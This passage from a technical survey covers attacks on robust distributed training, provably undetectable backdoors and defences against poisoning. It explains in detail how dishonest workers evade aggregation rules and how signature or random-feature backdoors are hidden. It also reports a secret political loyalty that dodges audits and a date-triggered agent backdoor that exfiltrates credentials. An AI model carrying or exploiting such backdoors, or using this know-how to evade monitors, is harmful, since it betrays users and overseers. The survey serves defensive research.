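Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, gives each worker's gradient $V_i$ a score:

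$$s(i)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest } n-f-2}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers and $f$ is the largest number that may be dishonest. The sum covers only the $n-f-2$ gradients closest to $V_i$. Krum uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Suppose five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.06, and two dishonest workers send identical values.

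| Each dishonest worker sends | Plain average | Krum's choice |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −13.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

Krum excludes extreme values but selects dishonest values when they are close to the others. It then moves the update further from the honest average than plain averaging does.

Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so it tolerates up to 48 dishonest workers in 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts a related rule to tolerate any number below half. Krum's guarantee also requires the true gradient to be large compared with the random error in each worker's estimate. With seven workers, two of them dishonest, the ratio must exceed seven to one. This can be hard to meet late in training, when the true gradient is often small.

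A better rule can't remove the attacker's influence entirely. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that, for every robust rule, the worst-case squared error divided by the variance of the honest gradients is at least

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

If 20 of 100 workers are dishonest, this comes to one third, so the attacker can sometimes move the result by about 0.58 standard deviations, whatever rule the defender uses.

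### Staying within the normal spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) turned that remaining influence into an attack in *A Little Is Enough*. If 24 of 50 workers are dishonest, they need two honest workers whose values lie further above the mean than theirs to form a majority of 26. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, about 4% of them, or two in 50, should lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The dishonest workers all send the value at that point, which is then likely to be the median. They can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data alone.

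Baruch and colleagues tested smaller shifts on CIFAR-10. The attacker controlled 20% of the workers in the sabotage test and 24% in the backdoor test. Trimmed mean discards extreme values separately for each weight, and Bulyan combines it with Krum.

| Aggregation rule | Relative fall in accuracy from sabotage | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
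| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the small shifts among many honest gradients. It is still unsafe, since one worker can send an extreme value. On handwritten digits, a stronger version of the backdoor attack also worked 100% of the time under plain averaging.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, Krum can choose a small gradient that points the opposite way from the honest average. Both attacks remain standard tests for new defences, including the one in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026). *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that an attacker who controls a worker's gradients can harm a model's performance on new examples more than one who only poisons the worker's data.

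Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, used the same idea for a harmless purpose, to let data owners prove that a jointly trained language model had used their text. They kept the watermarked updates close to the normal ones, so each made only a small change, but the changes added up over many rounds. The watermark survived RandEigen, which they consider the strongest practical robust aggregation rule, and was detectable when only 3.3% of the data carried it. A statistical watermark is much simpler than a secret loyalty, but the result shows that small, consistent changes can accumulate despite a strong filter.

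Robust averaging doesn't apply when workers hold different layers of the model, because each passes its results to the next and there is nothing to average. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) place trusted machines between the layers to compare each worker's output with a running average. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights across as many as 176 workers and caught most of the damaging attacks. They argue that the weaker attacks that sometimes got through have little effect on whether training succeeds. This is reassuring about sabotage but is little evidence of protection against backdoors, which an attacker can plant without disrupting training.

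All these defences assume that some workers are honest. This assumption is reasonable when separate organisations contribute machines. But the workers in a single company's cluster typically run the same training code, so one change to a shared package can compromise every worker at once.

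## Hidden changes that no efficient test can find

A defender can expose tampering by comparison with an untouched copy, an approved version of the code or an earlier hash. Without any of these, the defender must look for the backdoor in the finished model itself. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient test if certain mathematical problems are as hard as modern encryption requires.

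### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the definitions that later work uses. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so it can sell this service to applicants.

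An honest training algorithm produces a classifier $h$. The attacker's algorithm produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key, which lets the attacker turn any input into a nearby one that $\tilde h$ classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $A$ outputs 1 when it classifies a model as altered, and $n$ is the security parameter, which we can think of as the key length. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The gap is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, as $2^{-n}$ does. A test that flags 30% of backdoored models must therefore flag almost exactly 30% of honest ones. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the backdoored model must be as accurate as an honest one.

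A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can find it by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can find it even by reading the whole model, including every weight. A separate property, non-replicability, means that someone who has seen many altered inputs still can't make a new one without the key.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

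A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature. To build the backdoor, the attacker adds a signature checker to a trained model. The altered model treats part of each input as a message $w$, one bit as a requested answer $y$, and $n$ further bits as a signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

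To use the backdoor, the attacker leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to the desired answer, signs the pair, and writes the signature into the remaining bits. This changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. In the loan example, the signature could go into the low-order digits of the applicant's figures.

The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, so do secure signature schemes. The original and altered models give the same answer unless the input contains a valid signature, so a tester who found any difference would have forged a signature. The method works on any classifier and doesn't need the training data. It is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help an observer make new ones.

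Someone who reads the weights may recognise the checker, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the checker can be as shallow as four layers, which would make it less conspicuous in a deep network, but they didn't prove it would stay hidden.

Fine-tuning may not remove the checker either. The checker rejects every ordinary input, so small changes to its weights typically don't change the output, and the gradient for those weights is zero. The paper also proves that any network can be made immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote, because changing any single weight can't change the result. A defender would probably notice a network that fine-tuning can't change, so protecting only the checker seems more realistic for an attacker. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but AdamW also shrinks weights whose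 gradient is zero, so long fine-tuning with it might eventually damage the checker.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The paper's white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

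An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ with few non-zero entries, then draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Adding $s$ to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, plus some number of whole cycles, which reverses its sign.

Suppose that $g_i\cdot x+b_i$ is 0.1 for some application and $g_i\cdot s$ is 2.5. The feature is originally $\cos(36°)$, or 0.81. After the attacker adds $s$, the sum is 2.6 and the feature is $\cos(936°)$, or −0.81. The same happens to every feature, so the total changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval, whatever output weights the model has learned. (The proof assumes that no input lies extremely close to the decision boundary.)

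The tampered vectors look normally distributed except along $s$, where they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Detecting those layers without knowing $s$ is a version of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $s$ and easily copy the backdoor.

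A second version uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The attacker hides a direction in which the random weights vary slightly more than they should. The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding such a direction, is hard.

### Why re-running the code is not enough

In both random-feature constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The company can use the bank's data, run the agreed code and learn the output weights honestly. It can also hand over the random numbers, because no efficient test can distinguish them from genuine ones. An auditor who re-runs the code with those numbers will get the same backdoored model and conclude that training went as declared. Statistical tests such as RNGGuard's would not detect the tampering, because they are also efficient tests.

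The auditor must therefore establish where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, that the trainer could prove it sampled them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. A committed public seed would serve the same purpose. Recording the seed is more useful than recording the numbers, because an attacker would have to find a seed whose output lined up with a secret vector. This protection works only if the auditor's generator has not been tampered with.

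### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. If no efficient test can separate altered models from honest ones, and in practice defenders can run only efficient tests, then no inspection can certify that a finished model is clean. This reasoning is valid, but it applies only in the settings the theorems cover.

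For testers who can read the weights, the 2022 proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the untampered weights in such a network come from a known distribution, so it is clear what an unaltered layer should look like. The weights of a pre-trained model have no known distribution. Ordinary training by gradient descent would also keep changing the tampered layer, and the 2022 paper left open whether the backdoor would survive.

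The random Fourier features backdoor is provably hidden, but it doesn't give its owner an advantage over other attackers. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that are more effective than the owner's.

A hidden change of this kind can be made to a deep network whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ numbers. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers can train normally but must roughly preserve distances. The attacker draws the matrix so that multiplying it by a secret vector $z$ gives a result close to zero. The network then gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, whatever $x$ is. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network treated an ankle boot and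 an altered version of it as much more alike than two ordinary ankle boots. Such an attack could produce false matches in a system that compares images.

This backdoor is hard to detect because honest random matrices also have vectors that they map almost to zero. The attacker simply knows one, and finding one independently is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one with an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 10% when the layer compresses its input a hundredfold and 1% when it does so ten-thousandfold, so the guarantee is strong only for heavy compression.

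Other recent work studies models closer to those people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the sparse PCA idea to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Bogdanov and colleagues note that these results concern more practical settings than their own but rely on different assumptions and weaker notions of undetectability.

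The word "efficient" also limits the theorems, which describe what happens as the security parameter grows rather than how long a test would take on a particular model. An attacker would still have to choose a key long enough to be secure and fit the mechanism into the network. The hardness assumptions could also turn out to be false, although researchers have studied the lattice problems extensively because new encryption standards depend on them. I therefore worry more about whether a construction applies to a given model than about whether its cryptography will fail.

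### Backdoors in language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) describe a backdoor for any neural network that its developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. They assume a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same size and behavior. Their backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

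Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a key, so the attack on language models uses steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking content. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. The theorem also applies only if honest developers obfuscate their models, so it does not cover a developer who releases ordinary weights.

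In 2024, Draguns and colleagues hid a backdoor in a transformer by building cryptographic functions into its weights. Even someone who reads those weights can't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that this falls short of full white-box undetectability. A defender might therefore notice that something is wrong with the model but be unable to find out what the backdoor does.

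| What the attacker does | Proved hidden from someone who reads the weights? | Assumption behind the proof | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a signature checker | No | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Tampers with random cosine features | Yes | Lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer with fixed random weights |
| Tampers with random ReLU features | Yes | Sparse PCA is hard | One hidden layer with fixed random weights |
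| Tampers with a fixed compressing layer | Yes, up to a small advantage | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping others from using it | Some deep networks |
| Adds a backdoor before obfuscation | Yes | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Neural networks that the developer obfuscates |

### Whether poisoned data could do the same

These attackers all directly choose the model's random numbers, weights or structure. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only poison the training data, and proves that the labels of poisoned examples can't give them the same protection.

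If an attacker can use 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs should trigger a backdoor, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises the same triggers. The attacker can't use this method to teach a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as a cryptographic signature check.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a harder rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides scored between 48% and 51%, where guessing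 would give 50%. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

The theorem is encouraging, but it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are usually the hardest thing to get. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. In a further test, the defender searched the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger combined up to eight strings and usually failed with ten. But the search looked for inputs that would produce the attacker's fixed response, which a real defender probably wouldn't know.

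Ordinary fine-tuning can leave even plainer evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports identifying part of a trigger phrase from the weights alone. So there is little reason so far to think that ordinary poisoning produces cryptographically hidden backdoors. But an attacker with covert access may also be able to replace the random number generator or edit a checkpoint, which would give them the kind of control that the cryptographic constructions need.

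### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes protect a model against a backdoor without knowing whether it has one. The 2022 paper proposed making many copies of an input, adding random noise to each, and averaging the model's answers, so that a small change to the input can no longer change the result much. Adding more noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can design a backdoor that relies on changes too large for that amount to protect against.

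*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic problem with averaging, which assumes that the model is uncorrupted at most points near the input. A malicious trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood. The paper proposes instead querying the model at random points that are each typical of ordinary data. A model that is accurate on average must be right at most such points, wherever the attacker has hidden the backdoor.

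This works when the true answers follow a known kind of pattern, such as a straight line. Suppose the true rule is $y=3x+2$ and the attacker has corrupted the model's answers around $x=0$. The defender queries the model at 4 and 5, gets 14 and 17, and extends the line back to 0, where the answer should be 2. In many dimensions, the full method repeatedly picks two random points on a line through the input, extends the pattern from them to the input, and takes the median of the results. It needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

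However, small errors grow. If the model had answered 14.1 and 16.9, the estimate at 0 would have been 2.9, turning errors of 0.1 into an error of 0.9. In $n$ dimensions, errors can grow roughly in proportion to $n$. An improved method reduces this growth to about $n^{0.9}$ if any noise in the true labels is not malicious.

Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. For the functions with yes-or-no inputs, the defender uses the suspect model to identify which patterns matter, then measures their strength on fresh data and builds a clean model.

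The defender can use any of these methods without trusting the suspect model, and can easily check the model's average accuracy. But the methods all rely on the true answers having a simple structure. Loan decisions might come close to this, but nobody has shown that a language model's correct responses do. The result proves that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed, but it doesn't yet give language model developers a way to do this.

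### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the backdoor in advance if they can recognise a triggered input when someone submits it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from a known class and a distribution of inputs.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
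3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If $d$ is 1,000, the altered behaviour must affect far fewer than one input in 1,000 for the defender to win this reliably.

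Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against. The defender trains several new models on small random samples of the suspect function's own answers, then has them vote on the input in question. If the altered answers are rare, most samples won't contain any, so the new models will reproduce the original behaviour. A different answer from the suspect function then suggests that the input contains a trigger.

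If functions in the class can be learned efficiently, this defence is efficient too. Defence can also be easier than learning. For example, in a decision tree, an answer that applies to very few inputs needs a long path of conditions, so when inputs are uniformly random the defender can check the length of the path. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably sized logical circuits.

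The random trigger makes the defender's task easier than in practice, where an attacker can choose a convenient one. Christiano and colleagues explain that if the attacker could choose the trigger before the original function, the original and altered functions could be interchangeable, and no defence would work. Like deep partition aggregation, the voting strategy would take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

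They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their proof, but find it more plausible that a trained model would be hard to understand in a looser sense. Even then, a defender who can examine the training process may have an advantage over one who sees only the finished model. In their impossibility proof, anyone who had the original key used to build the altered function could easily detect the trigger.

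## Detecting tampering in data, training records and finished models

Besides the weights, a developer who trained a model can examine the data, the recorded losses and rewards, and the saved checkpoints. These may all contain signs of tampering, provided the attacker couldn't edit them. They are especially important because some backdoors are provably undetectable in the finished model.

### Searching the training data

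Suppose an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents, enough for the gibberish backdoor, among 100 million. If reviewers read $n$ of $N$ documents at random, their chance of seeing at least one of $k$ poisoned documents is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

Reviewers who read 100,000 documents have a 22% chance of encountering a poisoned one. They would need to read about 1.2 million for a 95% chance, and they would still have to recognise the poison. If they recognised it 40% of the time, reading 100,000 documents would expose the attack about 10% of the time.

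A language model can read far more than people can, so false alarms become the bigger problem. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes a test of this kind of screening. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would favour a particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. They made three training sets by diluting the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated 100 random conversations from each set on a five-point scale of concern.

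| Poisoned share of the set | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations given the top rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The researchers consider a single flagged example enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable for a dataset of this kind. But the monitor also gave its top rating to two clean conversations each time, about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, searching 100 million documents that include 250 poisoned ones would produce about 2 million false alarms and perhaps 100 correct detections. The poisoned conversations also openly encouraged extreme acts, so they were much easier to recognise than data written to pass screening.

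Outlier tests can catch poisoned examples that read normally. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) cites two from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which both examine a model's internal representation of each training example. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which these representations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. A share $\varepsilon$ of the examples at a distance $\delta$ from the rest adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction.

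Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction and the poisoned examples sit 10 standard deviations away. If they make up 5% of the data, they add 4.75 to the variance in their direction, which makes it the largest, but 250 of them among 100 million examples add only 0.00025, and the test will probably pick some other direction. Outlier tests are therefore much more promising for a small fine-tuning set than for a pre-training corpus.

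### Tracing a behaviour back to examples

Once someone has seen a model misbehave, they can ask which examples taught it to. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this but costs far too much. A common shortcut estimates what one more training step on example $k$ would do:

$$I_k \approx -\eta\,\nabla B\cdot\nabla \ell_k$$

$B$ is a number that measures the behaviour, $\ell_k$ is the loss on the example, and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\nabla B$ is (2, 1), $\nabla\ell_k$ is (−3, 0) and $\eta$ is 0.1, the score is +0.6, so another step on that example would strengthen the behaviour.

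Methods for estimating the influence of training examples often rank the same examples differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that approximation error is only part of the reason. They used an image classifier simple enough for them to compute the effects accurately. The ranking changed significantly depending on whether they measured the behaviour by the model's raw score for an answer or by the loss. The effect of one more training step was also nearly uncorrelated with the effect of retraining to completion. An investigator looking into a secret loyalty should therefore choose a measure close to the misconduct, such as how strongly the model prefers the answer that favours the principal.

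It is hard to know how well tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data would work after a real attack. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests tracing on planted poison because nobody knows what in a real corpus causes a given behaviour. Tracing also can't begin until someone has seen the behaviour, and a secret trigger is meant to keep it hidden.

### Losses, gradients and rewards

Averaging over a batch hides small amounts of poisoned data. One poisoned sequence with a loss 5 above normal raises the mean loss of a batch of 4,096, the K2 flagship's batch size, by only 0.0012. If the losses of ordinary sequences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean already varies by about 0.008 between batches. Gradient norms have the same weakness, because the batch gradient is also an average. Recording the loss of every sequence would make the poisoned one stand out, along with a great deal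 of harmless but unusual text.

The final training loss may not reveal even a large amount of poisoned data. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned AI agents to work normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then add a hidden tool call that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. In 161 runs with different amounts of data, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had final training losses within 0.007 of each other, yet the attack worked 23% of the time in one and 99.7% in another.

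Reward records can expose crude tampering, such as scores outside the possible range. Smaller changes are harder to see. If a verifier records 10,000 pass-or-fail scores and the true pass rate is 50%, chance moves the recorded rate by about half a percentage point. Changing 100 failures to passes raises it by one point, which might look suspicious in a stable system, but pass rates normally rise as a model learns. An attacker can also change 50 scores in each direction and leave the average unchanged. Recording separate pass rates for each type of task and counting the groups dropped because of reported crashes would make such tampering harder to hide.

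Old checkpoints may reveal more than any of these curves. For comparison with the secret loyalty, the researchers trained a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger. It worked every time after 896 training examples but was still poorly hidden. After about 1,024 examples, the model gave the attacker's response to 21% of inputs without the trigger. By 16,000 examples, that had fallen to 1%. This is a good reason to keep intermediate checkpoints and to follow Banerjee and Aarne's advice to audit models throughout development.

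### Comparison with a clean run

A defender can compare a suspect model with a second model trained in the same way on data known to be clean. For the SilentCall agents, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the clean model on the same conversations without the poisoned half, and measured how far each model's weights had moved from those of the base model. By this measure, the poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one at 4 billion weights and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. Internal activity on ordinary prompts differed less, by factors of 1.04 and 1.20.

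They had only one clean twin at each size, so they couldn't measure how much clean runs differ from one another. Khilar's method of reading triggers from weights addresses this by using several clean fine-tunes, and five are enough. It scores how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the shared base model. Khilar therefore measured how far each score lay above the average for clean models. Because training recipes differed, the method still flagged two of six clean models until Khilar also rescaled each model's overall change.

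Training a second model for comparison, on data believed to be clean, would roughly double the cost of a large pre-training run. The comparison would be useless if that data contained the same poison.

### Questioning the model

The secret loyalty models encouraged the harmful action in about 70% of test conversations that met the activating condition, and the models trained on diluted poison did so in 55.5% to 64.5%. The researchers looked for the loyalty without using the training data by questioning the models directly, writing the start of their answers, and having them write both sides of a conversation. These techniques all failed when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist, and still failed when the auditor also knew the activating condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name but not the condition, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on the main models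 and about 3% on those trained on diluted poison.

An auditor who had the data would have done much better, since the monitor found poison in every sample of 100 conversations. Each diluted model was exposed to poisoned examples roughly 48,000 times during training, so the experiment shows that adding clean data doesn't remove the loyalty, but not how little poison would install it. Some audits also failed partly because the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike the training data.

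Giving an automated auditor called Petri both the politician and the condition caused a different problem, false positives. Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but an untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. Comparing politicians helped. In a separate test of one model, prompts naming the true principal produced loyal answers 18% of the time, against 4% to 8% for prompts naming four other politicians.

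A defender could repeat this comparison for every plausible principal and condition. Testing 50 principals under 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 conversations. A large developer could probably run that many, although the researchers think an exhaustive search would take too much computation. It is harder to make sure the right condition is on the list of conditions to test.

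Auditors who don't know what they are looking for may also find goals that aren't there. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 50 answers from a Llama model with no planted goal. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor correctly found no goal only 8% of the time. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time. When it was wrong, it usually reported a vague aim of maximising user engagement.

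Standard benchmarks did not help detect SilentCall. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the clean version on TruthfulQA.

### Recovering the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that might activate a backdoor. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), it was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster, but it worked best on small models with clean examples for comparison.

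Inversion can fail when a backdoor doesn't have the expected form. *BadBone* (2026) describes an attack on ready-made image models that users adapt by learning a border of pixels to put around every picture. The backdoor needs both a learned border and a small patch in the picture, and with both it worked about 97% to 99% of the time in the reported tests. With the patch alone, one backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of images, the same as a clean model.

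The researchers tested six published defences. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for triggers, failed to flag any of the six backdoored models they examined. MNTD, a set of classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models, caught the two built on the BiT network but mostly missed the four ResNets. The other three try to remove backdoors. NAD left the backdoor working 99% of the time, D-BR left it in place and ruined the model, and CLP removed it but reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 52%.

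Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes these results to the backdoor being dormant during the checks. That fits the removal methods, which the researchers applied before adapting the models. It doesn't explain why the three detectors failed, because the researchers ran them on adapted models, where the patch alone could activate the backdoor. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) had already reported a similar gap in ABS, which looked for a single unit responsible for a backdoor and missed a backdoor that needed two shapes in the same image.

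Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in training data the model has memorised. It prompts a model with the markers that normally structure a chat, which can make a backdoored model reproduce some of its poisoned training data. It then ranks phrases from this text as possible triggers. A likely trigger draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes its output much more predictable. The scanner needs the model's weights but no clean model for comparison.

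*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. False alarms also matter more when backdoors are rare. If one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and a scanner found 88% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, only about 8% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

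All 41 backdoors produced a fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that more varied behaviour is harder to detect, which is a serious limitation for detecting secret loyalties. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor activated by a topic would show up in freely generated text. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea that backdoors leak into generated text, but not Microsoft's full scanner.

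Khilar's method works without running the suspect model. It ranked part of the trigger above every other token in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models were small, and the defender needs both the base model and clean fine-tunes.

### Probes and monitors

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity and gives a warning when the total is high. Probes have separated triggered from ordinary behaviour almost perfectly in several experiments, but many of them learned from examples containing the trigger, and a real defender wouldn't have such examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one probe that succeeded after learning from general examples without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor.

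*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) needs no examples because it compares a fine-tuned model with its base. It finds the main directions in which the weights changed, then flags prompts that produce strong activity along them. Khilar reports that this catches 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false alarms. The method can detect a backdoor only when someone uses it, but that may be early enough to block the response.

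Pallakonda and colleagues tested two further methods on SilentCall. In the first, they gave the models ordinary requests and greatly increased the randomness of their output. At the highest setting, the poisoned models made the harmful call in 2% to 4% of answers, while the clean twins never did in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers knew which call to look for.

Their other method checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier caught every harmful call but also flagged 16% of legitimate ones. Sending the most serious cases to a language model that could read the conversation reduced the false alarm rate to 1.73%. All the harmful calls were copies of a single call, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the method would catch other attacks.

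| Method | What the defender needs | Detection in tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating conversations for concern | Training data | Roughly a third to a half of poisoned conversations | About 2% of clean conversations |
| Questioning about a loyalty | Access to the model and the principal's name | At most 17% of attempts | None in untrained models after checking by hand |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
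| Khilar's token ranking | Weights, base model, clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models after rescaling |
| Comparing weights with a clean twin | Base model, training recipe, clean data | Larger change at both model sizes | Not measured |
| Checking tool calls | The calls themselves | Every copy of one harmful call | 1.73% of legitimate calls |

### Planted backdoors and real ones

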